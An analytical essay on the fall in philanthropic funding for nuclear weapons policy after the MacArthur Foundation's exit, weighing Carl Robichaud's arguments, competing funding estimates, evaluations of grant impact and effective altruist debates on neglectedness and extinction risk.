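# Carl Robichaud on the decline of philanthropic funding for nuclear weapons policy

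## How much money the field had and how much it lost

Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy program at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on where to give. He argues that private donors spend far too little on reducing the danger of nuclear war, and that the sum shrank further when the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest of those donors, stopped funding this work. Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York, another of the big foundations, from 2008 to 2021 and joined Longview full time in September 2022.

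Longview is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Robichaud came to it from the older nuclear risk reduction field, which consists of think tanks, university centers, advocacy groups and dialogue organizers that work outside government to make nuclear war less likely. Many of these groups are small and depend on a few foundations, so one foundation's decision can cost them a large part of their income.

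Robichaud's case is spread over several texts, some of them by other people. His fullest statement is a long interview from February 2023, Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, which covers funding near the end. Parts of the published transcript read like a machine's paraphrase, so only the gist is safe to use. *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* is a set of notes on a call with him while he was at Carnegie, compiled by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. A colleague wrote the 2022 post in which Longview Philanthropy announced its nuclear program. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a web page from 2026, is the organization's own statement.

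The most striking claim about the loss, that the field lost half its money, appears in the colleague's post and in the introduction by the podcast host, who was also a Longview colleague. In the funding part of the interview, Robichaud gives a total of about $50 million a year and says MacArthur was the largest funder until recently, but he doesn't put a percentage on the loss.

### The field in 2014

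The 2014 notes provide a baseline from before MacArthur's exit and the burst of spending that preceded it. Robichaud estimated that Carnegie and MacArthur each gave about $10 million a year to nuclear issues. The Ploughshares Fund gave $4–5 million, and the Stanton Foundation paid for fellowships and academic chairs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that runs its own projects, had a budget of around $18 million.

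The three grantmakers with figures account for $24–25 million. Including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which spends most of its money on its own operations, raises the total to $42–43 million. Adding funders' figures together can also count the same money twice when one funder makes grants to another, as MacArthur later did to both the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Ploughshares.

In 2014, Robichaud already thought the field was underfunded compared with other issues of great concern. He said research capacity was strong but singled out advocacy as a gap, because Carnegie, MacArthur and Stanton funded none. The Hewlett Foundation had by then left nuclear issues. Robichaud made this complaint about funding levels more than six years before MacArthur decided to leave, so it does not depend on that decision.

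### MacArthur's withdrawal

Funding then increased. MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programs that aim at transformative change. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the sum at $100 million from 2015 to 2020. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, by the foundation's outside evaluators at the consultancy ORS Impact (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), counts 228 grants to 88 organizations, worth $100.8 million, between October 2014 and June 2020. That is about $17.5 million a year, well above the roughly $10 million that Robichaud had estimated in 2014. MacArthur was the largest nuclear funder from 2016 on.

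The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its strategy in late 2020 and, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), ended the program earlier than planned. It announced the change in February 2021, and the news spread that July, when Politico reported that the board had decided to phase the work out by the end of 2023. To ease its exit, MacArthur gave a final $30 million in capstone grants for 2021 to 2023.

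Funding fell in two steps as MacArthur went from roughly $17 million a year to $10 million in 2021, and then to nothing after 2023. The first step returned the foundation to about the level Robichaud had given for 2014, without adjusting for inflation. Only the second took the field below its 2014 level. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected little change in the field's total until the capstone ran out.

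The two steps also explain why writers disagree about when MacArthur left. Longview's web page gives 2020, when the Big Bet ended. MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* dates the exit to 2023, when the capstone closed. MacArthur Foundation staff made the last nuclear grants in 2022, grantees went on spending them, and the program formally closed in 2024. All of these dates are defensible, but a writer who dates the exit to 2020 and subtracts all of MacArthur's giving from the field's total from that year leaves out $30 million.

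Some organizations lost more than others. In Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the association's director said that MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget, a quarter of the funding for a staff of about a dozen. Toma mapped grants from 2014 to 2020 and found that MacArthur supported some of the biggest organizations and also a number of groups with few other major funders. The capstone gave ten anchor organizations $12.8 million to give them time to find new donors. By mid-2024, nearly half had found some replacement money, though the evaluators did not report that it matched what the organizations had lost. Most of the ten still worried about continuing their work as before.

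### Whether the field lost half its money

According to Longview's 2022 post, MacArthur accounted for roughly half of all philanthropic work in the sector "in recent years." The post cited the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, a tally by Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group of grants by foundations and public charities across 24 issue areas, which put MacArthur's share at 54% of $51.9 million in 2018. It also cited an ORS Impact figure of 45% of an $81 million field.

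Multiplying each total by MacArthur's share gives $28.0 million from MacArthur on the first count and $36.5 million on the second. All other funders gave $23.9 million on the first and $44.6 million on the second. The counts therefore differ by $8.5 million on MacArthur's giving and by more than $20 million on the other funders' giving, which is the money that remained after MacArthur's exit. The ORS Impact comparison is also likely to overstate MacArthur's share, because Gienapp and colleagues took MacArthur's giving from the foundation's internal records but the other funders' giving from the Index, which is incomplete because it relies on self-reports and omits anonymous donors.

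The figures in Toma's report imply a lower share for MacArthur, about 32%. She put private nuclear funding at an average of about $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020, with about $15 million of that from MacArthur. Toma was executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations, but she wrote the report in her own name.

Most later estimates seem to be rounded versions of this one. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor-advising group Founders Pledge, told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organization, that the total would fall from about $47 million to about $32 million, and he warned that these were point estimates with wide uncertainty. A Founders Pledge guide for donors rounds the remaining total to $30 million. Effective altruists also circulate a version in which the total drops from $50 million to $30 million. Rounding the starting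 figure up and the final figure down increases the estimated loss from 32% to 40%.

Toma's own forecast was the mildest. She expected Longview to bring in about $10 million a year against MacArthur's $15 million, leaving a gap of $5 million. But Longview had written in its post only that it thought it could make $10 million in grants if its staff found that much worth funding, without promising a fixed budget. Money on that scale did not arrive at first.

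| Estimate | Period | Field's yearly total | MacArthur's part, or the expected loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, from the Index | 2018 | $51.9 million | $28.0 million | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy, from ORS Impact | year not given | $81 million | $36.5 million | 45% |
| Rounded version | before and after the exit | $50 million, then $30 million | $20 million | 40% |
| Toma, MacArthur's share | 2014–2020 average | $47 million | $15 million | 32% |
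| Toma, net of expected new money | after 2023 | $47 million, then $42 million | $5 million | 11% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of year. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, the online database that Candid and the funders' group maintain:

| Year | Recorded nuclear funding |
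|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Longview's 54% is based on the highest of the six years. That year was also unusual for MacArthur, whose $28.0 million to $36.5 million would be between a quarter and just over a third of everything it gave in nearly six years of the program.

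Multi-year grants are the likely reason. If a foundation awards $900,000 in 2018 for three years of work, a tally by award date shows $900,000 in 2018 and nothing in the next two years, even though the grantee has $300,000 for each year. MacArthur's capstone grants are similarly uneven, since the foundation announced $21.3 million of them at once, to 28 organizations. A tally by award date shows nothing from MacArthur in 2023, though grantees still had its money on their books. Averaging over several years removes most of this distortion, which is a good reason to prefer Toma's figure of a third to Longview's figure of a half.

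The yearly totals fell by $50 million between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced its withdrawal. By 2021 they were $56.5 million below the 2018 level. Even the largest estimate of MacArthur's 2018 giving is only $36.5 million, so other funders' recorded grants must have fallen by at least $20 million. Some of that may again reflect the uneven timing of grants, or late reporting for the most recent years. But if any of it is real, MacArthur's withdrawal explains only part of the decline, and Robichaud's broader remark that philanthropy "has moved on" from nuclear weapons explains the rest better.

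The totals also depend on which grants count as nuclear. For 2018, the Index figure in Longview's post is $51.9 million and the Funding Map figure on Manifold is $83.7 million, though both come from the same two organizations. Perhaps funders filed more grants later, or the compilers changed which grants they coded as nuclear. A grant for talks between American and Chinese officials about crisis hotlines, or for a university center where one scholar in five works on weapons, can reasonably be included or left out. A narrower category can give a much smaller total. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial dialogues between rival powers that involve the United States receive $1–4 million a year in philanthropic funding.

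On this evidence, "half" was MacArthur's share of the field's funding in a peak year. About a third is a better estimate for the whole period, which is still a severe loss from one funder's exit.

### The 2026 figure

On its web page, Longview now puts total philanthropic funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, less than half of which goes to the work most relevant to reducing catastrophic risk. Longview also says that other funders never fully replaced MacArthur's money.

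The $45 million figure is at least 40% higher than the $30–32 million that Founders Pledge expected after the exit, which suggests a recovery. It is also only slightly below Toma's $47 million, which seems inconsistent with Longview's own account of a gap. Inflation explains part of this discrepancy. US prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, the midpoint of Toma's period, so $47 million then would be more than $60 million today, and the field would be over a quarter poorer in real terms.

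Longview has made more than 50 nuclear grants, and a group of funders it leads with Carnegie paid out $5.4 million in a first joint round. This new money could account for part of a $13–15 million rise, but probably not all of it, and some of the joint round came from funders who were already giving. A wider definition could explain the rest, or, more simply, $45 million could be an older average that nobody has updated. Longview doesn't tie the figure to a particular year, and the yearly series above stops at 2021, so funding may have recovered, but the figure alone doesn't show that it has.

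"Less than half" means at most about $22 million a year for the work Longview cares about most, preventing nuclear war among the United States, Russia and China. Robichaud said in the interview that large parts of the field still concentrate on keeping the bomb from new states and from terrorists. But much of MacArthur's Big Bet also went to such problems, above all the world's stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and would not meet Longview's narrower definition either. Part of the apparent drop from the old $47 million to today's $22 million therefore comes from counting fewer kinds of work.

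## Why MacArthur left and whether nuclear grants work

The funding gap MacArthur left is an opportunity for other donors only if nuclear grants do some good. If the foundation stopped because its grants had achieved little, a donor who fills the gap will probably achieve little too.

Robichaud thinks the grants were working. In his interview with Hear This Idea, he called MacArthur's exit a curious decision, because its outside evaluators had found significant impact, though no clear path to the program's very ambitious goal of eliminating fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and plutonium needed for bombs). He thinks the board ended the program because it didn't fit the "big bet" model, which he considers a poor fit for nuclear policy because success depends on events that no foundation controls. He praised MacArthur's generosity and staff, and said the difficulty of showing the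 board concrete results only partly explained the decision.

### What the evaluators found

The evaluation by Gienapp and colleagues supports much of this. They judged that progress so far gave no "line of sight", meaning no clear likelihood of success, to a more stable nuclear regime by 2025 or to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The regime is the treaties, norms and institutions through which governments manage nuclear technology. They did find that grantees had contributed to smaller achievements, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and workable options for Japan's surplus plutonium.

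But Robichaud's summary is more favorable to the grants than the evaluation was. The program was not on course to achieve a more stable regime by 2025 either, though that was a much more modest goal than ridding the world of fissile material. Gienapp and colleagues judged the regime considerably weaker in 2020 than when the program began, and thought it unclear whether MacArthur's mix of grants could prevent further decline by 2025 "or on any other timeline". The phrase "significant impact" matches the MacArthur Foundation's summary on its website. In the evaluation itself, Gienapp and colleagues credited the grants with short-term progress and a "palliative" effect on the regime.

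It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond MacArthur. The foundation warned that the evaluators had not assessed the wider field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report." That is a fair caution about the verdict, because a grantee can do good work without bringing about a global treaty. But the evidence behind the verdict is relevant to any donor. In 2017, after Donald Trump's election, MacArthur moved money toward protecting the regime, through work with Congress and unofficial talks with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and other nuclear funders pay for the same kinds of work.

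### Why the foundation stopped

Valerie Chang, who headed MacArthur's nuclear team, gave the foundation's public explanation in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. She said that the time-limited program had a midpoint review, and that the foundation decided to wind it down because the evaluation data showed no clear path to its goal.

MacArthur's other three big bets, on climate, criminal justice and Nigeria, have also been winding down, so ending a big bet does not by itself mean that MacArthur thought the cause was hopeless. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* puts spending on all four at $1.05 billion, with nuclear work receiving the least. The time limit explains why the nuclear program had to end eventually, and the evaluation helps explain why it ended early. Neither explains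 why MacArthur left the field altogether. It had funded security work since 1984, three decades before its big bets, and could have gone back to ordinary grants.

Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave her explanation for MacArthur's exit when effective altruists questioned her online. MacArthur's new president had reviewed its priorities. The board's knowledge of nuclear issues had faded since the Cold War, and the lead nuclear program officer had left for another foundation. By mid-2020, she said, the nuclear program had no champions inside MacArthur, and the leadership preferred climate and social justice. She added that MacArthur never explained why it scrapped nuclear funding entirely rather than choosing a better bet.

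This is compatible with the account from Chang, who explained the end of the big bet but left the larger question open. Rohlfing said that she could not speak for MacArthur, and she is not a neutral witness, because her organization had been one of its largest grantees. But a disappointing evaluation would do more damage to a program that nobody inside the foundation was defending. Poor results against the formal goal probably gave the new leadership a reason to do what it was already inclined to do.

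### Measuring a grant when the danger is growing

Robichaud's main defense of nuclear grants is that comparing conditions before and after a grant can make useful work look like a failure. When a danger is growing, the best available grant may only slow it, so the danger will still be greater afterward. Donors can more easily take credit for starting something useful or speeding up a good trend.

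Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk of nuclear war rises from 1.0% to 1.3% while a foundation is making grants, and that it would have reached 1.5% without them. A before-and-after comparison would show risk rising by 0.3 percentage points, even though the grants kept it 0.2 points lower than it would have been. If that 0.2-point difference lasted ten years, the chance of a war in that decade would be about 12.3% instead of 14.0%, an enormous return on some tens of millions of dollars.

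But nobody can observe the 1.5%. If the risk would have reached 1.3% without the grants, they did nothing, and if it would have reached only 1.2%, they did harm. The foundation sees the same rise in all three cases. In practice, nobody can observe the 1.3% either. Rohlfing (2021), in *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about half a percent a year and called this her own judgment. Such estimates are too rough to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points.

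Gienapp and colleagues ran into the same problem with much smaller questions. MacArthur had paid for 18 fellowship positions in congressional offices, and senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills in the 116th Congress. But senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a nuclear fellow. The evaluators could not tell how much the fellows had influenced their hosts, or whether the hosts would have acted anyway.

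Gienapp and colleagues did avoid the mistake Robichaud warns about, because they counted slowing a decline as an achievement. They classed gains as palliative if they eased a decline, stabilizing if they stopped it, and transformative if they reversed it. They credited grantees with palliative progress for keeping talks open while treaties collapsed. One grantee said of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018, that a slow death was better than a quick one. But Gienapp and colleagues still doubted that the grants could slow the decline enough. Robichaud's argument explains well why a board might undervalue such grants, but it doesn't answer that doubt.

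He returned to the subject in March 2023, a month after the podcast, when he recorded the Wilson Center's oral history *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2024). According to the archive's summary, which a language model drafted and a staff member reviewed, he stressed how hard it is to evaluate nuclear grants when their effect on policy is indirect.

### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Robichaud's best evidence that grants can matter comes from the end of the Cold War. In the 1980s, once the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev allowed it, foundations began paying for American and Soviet scientists to meet and discuss arms control. The scientists shared technical problems and came to trust one another. As the Soviet Union fell apart, the Soviet scientists told the Americans that there was no money left to control nuclear material. Guards and scientists were going unpaid, so material might disappear and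 experts might sell their skills to the highest bidder.

Robichaud says the US government had not yet recognized this danger. The American scientists warned about it, and pilot projects showed what could be done. Congress then created the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The program spent public money on better security at storage sites, systems for tracking material, and jobs that kept weapons scientists from working for countries such as North Korea or Iran. By Robichaud's account, very few of those scientists went to work elsewhere, and the known thefts of material were minor.

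This is close to an ideal result for a donor, because a small private sum tested an idea and a government then paid for it on a far larger scale. According to Open Philanthropy's 2014 notes, MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ford Foundation funded the early research and pilots, and Robichaud claimed that the program would otherwise have come much later, if at all.

Other insiders give different accounts. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, Benedict, Platz and Schlater trace the Nunn-Lugar program to research on "cooperative security", the idea that rival countries can make themselves safer by solving shared problems together. Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's security program from 1991 to 2005, recalls that experts discussed this idea with Nunn and Lugar at a foundation-funded gathering for members of Congress around 1992. Congress passed the first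 Nunn-Lugar law in late 1991, so either her date is slightly off or the gathering came too late to start the program. Rohlfing credits Carnegie's money and scholarship at Harvard.

In all of these accounts, foundations funded the people who developed the idea, and according to the 2014 notes, Nunn also sat on Carnegie's board. This is reasonable evidence that nuclear grants have contributed to something very large at least once. But the accounts differ on which grants mattered most, so it is unclear whether a donor hoping to repeat the success should fund scientists' exchanges, university research or meetings with senators.

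One success cannot show how often such grants fail, especially when Robichaud chose it because it succeeded. The circumstances were also unusual, because the Soviet successor states needed help and were willing to accept it, and the program had powerful sponsors in Congress. MacArthur's grantees in 2020 had credible proposals and good contacts, but the evaluators found little political will to adopt the proposals.

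The 2014 notes list other successes, including public opposition to the arms race in the 1980s and support for New START, a 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian warheads. Another is the research that produced the theory of deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Yet MacArthur used part of its capstone money to support researchers who challenge that theory, and Rohlfing calls deterrence outdated and inherently risky. Funders can evidently change government thinking and later disagree about whether the change was good.

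### The case that MacArthur was right to go

SoGive, a group that advises donors on charities, looked into nuclear funding in 2020 because it thought new money might limit the damage from MacArthur's departure. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that donors had a great opportunity. Several of them worked for organizations that depended on such donors. A minority thought MacArthur arguably had good reasons to leave, because it had spent a great deal without seeing enough impact. SoGive understood this as the opinion of outsiders and did not check whether anyone at MacArthur shared it.

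Other foundations' exits give the minority some support. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew from nuclear security in the 1990s because they saw few chances for grants to change policy. He says Hewlett and MacArthur later left for lack of measurable progress. Hewlett is a weaker example, because ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes that program as time-limited from the start. Even so, several well-informed funders have tried this field and left, so a new donor needs some reason to expect a better result.

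Onderco, who interviewed more than 40 people in the field, including Robichaud, also reached a discouraging conclusion. His answer to whether civil society has directly reduced the risk of nuclear use leans toward "not really," though he found that it had been more successful at building networks and bringing new people and ideas into the debate. The study is unlikely to have been biased toward such a bleak answer, since Carnegie paid for it and many of the people interviewed had spent their careers on this work.

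Robichaud's defense may also be impossible to disprove. If a funder can always say that things would have been worse without its grants, no record, however bad, will count against the grants.

Benjamin Todd, whose post urging donors to help fill the gap had prompted SoGive's comment, largely conceded the point. He agreed that tractability (how much of the problem extra money can solve) was the main argument against giving, and that MacArthur might have had good reasons to leave. Another commenter, who signed as BJS, replied that critics were confusing MacArthur's long history of nuclear grantmaking with its late bet on fissile material. BJS thought the bet was badly timed and said the evaluation covered only that bet. BJS also understood the full withdrawal to be the result of internal politics and shifting priorities, which is close to Rohlfing's account, but offered no evidence.

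The distinction is sound but less clean than the reply implies, because so much of the "bet" after 2017 was the field's usual work. A stronger defense came from an effective altruist who read the evaluation and compared nuclear grants to "hits-based giving", in which a funder expects most grants to fail and a few to succeed enough to justify the rest. The commenter's examples of hits, including Nunn-Lugar and the arms control agreements of the Nixon years, came under three presidents in about half a century. A five-year program could easily miss every such opportunity, and MacArthur's ran mostly under a president who was pulling out of agreements. However, a donor who accepts this reasoning may have to wait decades to find out whether it was wrong.

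SoGive also suggested that the loss of old funding might bring "creative destruction", in which the field would lose some talented people and momentum but gain room for fresh ideas. BJS agreed, and saw a chance to turn the field toward the danger of war between great powers. But when a firm fails in a market, its customers take their money to its rivals. MacArthur's money left the field, so new ideas will need new donors. There is also little sign that new people were replacing the old. Rohlfing said in 2021 that young people were leaving because they saw no career ladder. And Inside Philanthropy reported that $9.2 million of the first $21.3 million in capstone grants went to keeping existing nuclear dialogues going.

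Those donors can partly guard against the excuse that things would have been worse by asking for evidence of effects more direct than a lower risk of war. Before making a grant, they can ask which officials should use the work and what those officials might do differently. Gienapp and colleagues found a few results of this kind. One grantee reported that its wording had been written into law, and a representative of US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, requested one of the unofficial dialogues with Russians. Such results show that grantees reached people with power, but a donor still has to judge whether that made war less likely.

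## Whether nuclear risk is neglected

A donor who believes that some nuclear grants work still has to decide whether another dollar would do more good on nuclear risk than elsewhere. Effective altruists often start with neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives for its size. They assume that returns diminish because early funders pay for the best projects, so a dollar usually does more where others have spent little.

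A common simplification assumes that every 1% increase in spending on a problem does the same amount of good, so the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. An extra $1 million adds 2.1% to a field that spends $47 million a year but only 0.025% to one that spends $4 billion. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money would therefore do about 85 times as much good in the smaller field.

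### Robichaud's comparisons

In *Facing the risk of nuclear war in the 21st century*, a talk he gave to effective altruists in 2020 while still at Carnegie, Robichaud put all nuclear philanthropy worldwide at less than $50 million a year. He noted that Jeff Bezos had just pledged $10 billion to fight climate change. In his 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, he compared $50 million with the roughly $10 billion a year that philanthropists give to climate work. The transcript gives the ratio as 20, but it is 200. In Clearer Thinking's *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons* (2024), he lowered his estimate of the nuclear total to $30–40 million.

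Nuclear weapons policy receives about 0.005% of all philanthropy, according to Longview's description of its nuclear fund, which appears on a donation platform as Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Even within peace and security funding, nuclear issues received less than 1% in 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2022 opinion piece *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*.

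These figures show that the field is small, but they do not measure how much another dollar would achieve. Stopping climate change requires rebuilding the world's energy supply, whereas Robichaud argued in his talk that changing the minds of a few dozen officials could have an outsized effect on nuclear policy. If he is right, nuclear work needs far less money than climate work, and the 200-to-1 funding ratio exaggerates how much more neglected nuclear work is.

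Governments spend enormous sums on the weapons. Longview Philanthropy says the United States plans to spend about $946 billion on nuclear forces over the next decade. That is about $95 billion a year, or 2,100 times Longview's current figure of $45 million for annual philanthropic funding. Whether this spending counts against the claim that nuclear risk is neglected depends on one's opinion of deterrence. As Robichaud acknowledged, some people regard the weapons as an investment in preventing war, because a deterrent has to be credible. Others find this circular, since without nuclear weapons there would be no risk of nuclear war.

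Longview also argues that the danger is growing. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, and China is building roughly 100 warheads a year. If the danger grows while funding stays flat, the problem becomes more neglected.

### Why donors stay away

Robichaud thinks most donors misjudge the problem. Some believe it went away with the Cold War, and others that nobody can solve it. He told Hear This Idea that many people now running governments and foundations have never seen a nuclear crisis. He also told Clearer Thinking that donors like to fund visible, positive change, while success in this field mostly means that something terrible doesn't happen.

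It matters why other donors have stayed away, because a small budget is a good sign for a new donor only if they did so by mistake. If they looked carefully and concluded that money could do little, the small budget is evidence of low tractability. Robichaud's explanation fits MacArthur, which had funded the field for decades, much less well than it fits donors who have never thought about nuclear weapons. In the 2020 talk, he admitted that he might be overestimating tractability. He said that President Obama had come to office wanting sensible nuclear reforms and that the bureaucracy had largely frustrated him.

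### Which pool of money counts

Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who has published detailed estimates of the risk from nuclear war, made the strongest objection to the argument from MacArthur's exit. He wrote in a forum comment that people who discuss the funding gap often assume a large fall in philanthropy makes the next dollar much more valuable. He doubted this because philanthropy is only about 1% of all spending on nuclear risk.

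Grilo took the total from 80,000 Hours, which had guessed that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on the problem. He fitted a probability distribution to that range and used its mean, $4.04 billion. The $47 million from philanthropy is 1.16% of that.

Under the simplification above, losing $15 million from a $47 million pool raises the value of another dollar from 1/47 to 1/32, an increase of 47%. Losing the same amount from a $4.04 billion pool raises it by about 0.4%. The wide range of the original guess makes little difference, because even with a $1 billion pool the increase is only 1.5%.

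So the dispute is about which money serves the same purpose as philanthropic funding, and the answer could be only some of it. In the table below, the shares in the left-hand column are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them using Grilo's total and the loss of $15 million.

| Share of non-philanthropic spending that does the same work | Relevant pool before the exit | Rise in the value of another dollar |
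|---|---|---|
| 0% | $47 million | 47% |
| 1% | $87 million | 21% |
| 10% | $446 million | 3.5% |
| 100% | $4.04 billion | 0.4% |

An overlap of 1% cuts the effect by more than half, and an overlap of 10% leaves little of it. Anyone who cites MacArthur's exit as a reason to give therefore has to show that governments do almost none of the work in question.

### Whether private money does different work

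Longview answers that philanthropy pays for work that governments and militaries "cannot or will not do themselves." Robichaud argued something similar in 2020, saying that governments spend only a "tiny fraction" of their nuclear budgets on reducing the risk of war and most of the rest on the weapons and the systems that support them. They also spend quite a bit on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which he thought reduces some risks but doesn't address the central problem.

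This doesn't refute Grilo's figure. 80,000 Hours had adjusted its range for quality, and its upper limit of $10 billion is far below what the United States alone spends on nuclear forces, so the total never included most of the money for weapons. Longview puts the US federal budget for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year. If that money should be counted, MacArthur's exit raised the value of another dollar by only 0.6%. Longview says that cuts to this budget have been proposed, and a 1% cut would remove $23 million, more than MacArthur gave in an average year.

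The case that nuclear risk is neglected is more convincing for work that governments are poorly placed to do. Governments rarely pay people to argue against their own weapons programs, which is partly what Robichaud means when he says that philanthropy can audit the conventional wisdom. Private groups can also meet people whom officials can't. Robichaud told Hear This Idea that the heads of Soviet weapons laboratories would never have opened their doors to the State Department or the CIA, but they did talk to American scientists. Benjamin Todd similarly argues that a national government can't easily sponsor lobbying.

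The most concrete example comes from Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, who said in a forum question-and-answer session that only one unofficial or semi-official dialogue between the United States and China focused on strategic nuclear issues, and that starting another would cost about $250,000 a year. If that is right, this work receives very little funding, and the billions that governments spend on securing uranium have almost no bearing on whether it is neglected.

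But Ruhl also listed several public sources of money for outside experts, including the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and an academic program run by US Strategic Command. Defense contractors fund think tanks too. A donor who supports general research or trains young analysts is therefore adding to a larger pool of money than one who pays for talks with Chinese experts. Ruhl considers most of the work funded by government and contractors muddled and too supportive of existing programs, which is plausible, though he manages a fund that pays for the alternative.

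Public money can also make private money more valuable, as it did when Congress funded the Nunn-Lugar program. The simple rule of diminishing returns does not account for this effect.

Another commenter on the forum doubted that the field was short of money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in only $14 million, but it had net assets of $79 million, about four years' spending. This is a fair point about one large organization, which also works on biosecurity, but it is weak evidence about the finances of the small groups that depended on MacArthur and had few other funders.

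On balance, the fall in funding is a weak reason to give to the field as a whole. A better reason is that little money goes to dialogue with China or to independent criticism of weapons plans, and this would be just as good a reason if MacArthur had never funded the field.

### The risk of extinction

Grilo's other objection is about the size of the problem. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and so consider human extinction far worse than a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves survivors to rebuild. Grilo estimates the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year between 2025 and 2050, or about one in 170 billion.

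He started with forecasts on the site Metaculus, which implied a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war. He put the chance that such a war would throw up enough soot to cause a global food shortage at 4.22%, and the chance that humanity would then die out at one in a million. Multiplying the three gave an annual extinction risk of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ by this route. He then took the geometric mean of that and a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he had derived from the death tolls of past wars.

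The one-in-a-million step is the weakest. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which gives the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, but he applied it to a year in which the world is already starving. He had some grounds for optimism, since models suggest that Australia could still grow plenty of food. But if the chance were one in a hundred, multiplying the three numbers would give about 5.5 in a million a year. That is more than half of the 10 in a million that Grilo assigns to extinction from AI, whereas his published figures make AI 1.7 million times as dangerous. His exact number therefore deserves little weight, and he himself advises skepticism about models that produce such low risks.

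Robichaud agrees that a nuclear war probably would not threaten all of humanity, as he told Hear This Idea. He told Clearer Thinking that extinction was implausible outside extreme scenarios of nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. But he argues that a nuclear war would be bad enough without causing extinction. He said it would also put humanity on a different course, because he doesn't think the first nuclear war would be the last.

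Further wars would make a bad outcome worse, but their effect is hard to estimate. Grilo complains that when research lowers the estimated risk from a well-understood effect such as famine, people tend to fall back on effects that nobody understands. He also thinks civilization would very probably recover from a collapse.

In August 2023, effective altruists argued about whether humanity would recover from a nuclear war, after Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, asked on their forum why the movement didn't give nuclear risk a higher priority. Nathan Young thought that even if only 1,000 to 10,000 people survived, humanity would have a 60–90% chance of being fine in the long run. Matt Lerner, research director at Founders Pledge, replied that the evidence was too thin to be so confident, and that so small a population would be at serious risk. Denkenberger, who works on nuclear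 risk, added that recovery might take 100,000 years, long enough for a supervolcano to kill the survivors, and that the Industrial Revolution had happened only once. Young accepted that nuclear weapons certainly exist, while the dangers from AI and engineered diseases were more speculative, and said that this might justify more nuclear funding.

A donor who cares mainly about people alive today doesn't need to settle this dispute. Robichaud cites estimates that a nuclear war in the early 1960s would have killed 300 to 500 million people in the first few days. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a war that kills 300 million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 300,000 deaths a year.

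Grilo's own estimate supports giving on these grounds. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals was about 5,250 times as cost-effective at saving healthy years of life as the top charities of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Grilo thinks the true figure is only 1% of that, which would still make the lobbying more than 50 times as cost-effective. He objects to nuclear grants as a way of preventing extinction, and tells donors with that goal to fund work on AI.

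### How effective altruists responded

The effective altruism community was giving almost no money to nuclear security, according to *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a post on the movement's forum. In early 2024, Grilo counted $15.3 million that grantmakers close to effective altruism had directed to nuclear risk in total, about what MacArthur gave in an average year. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these grantmakers, had raised its bar for grants and chosen to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity.

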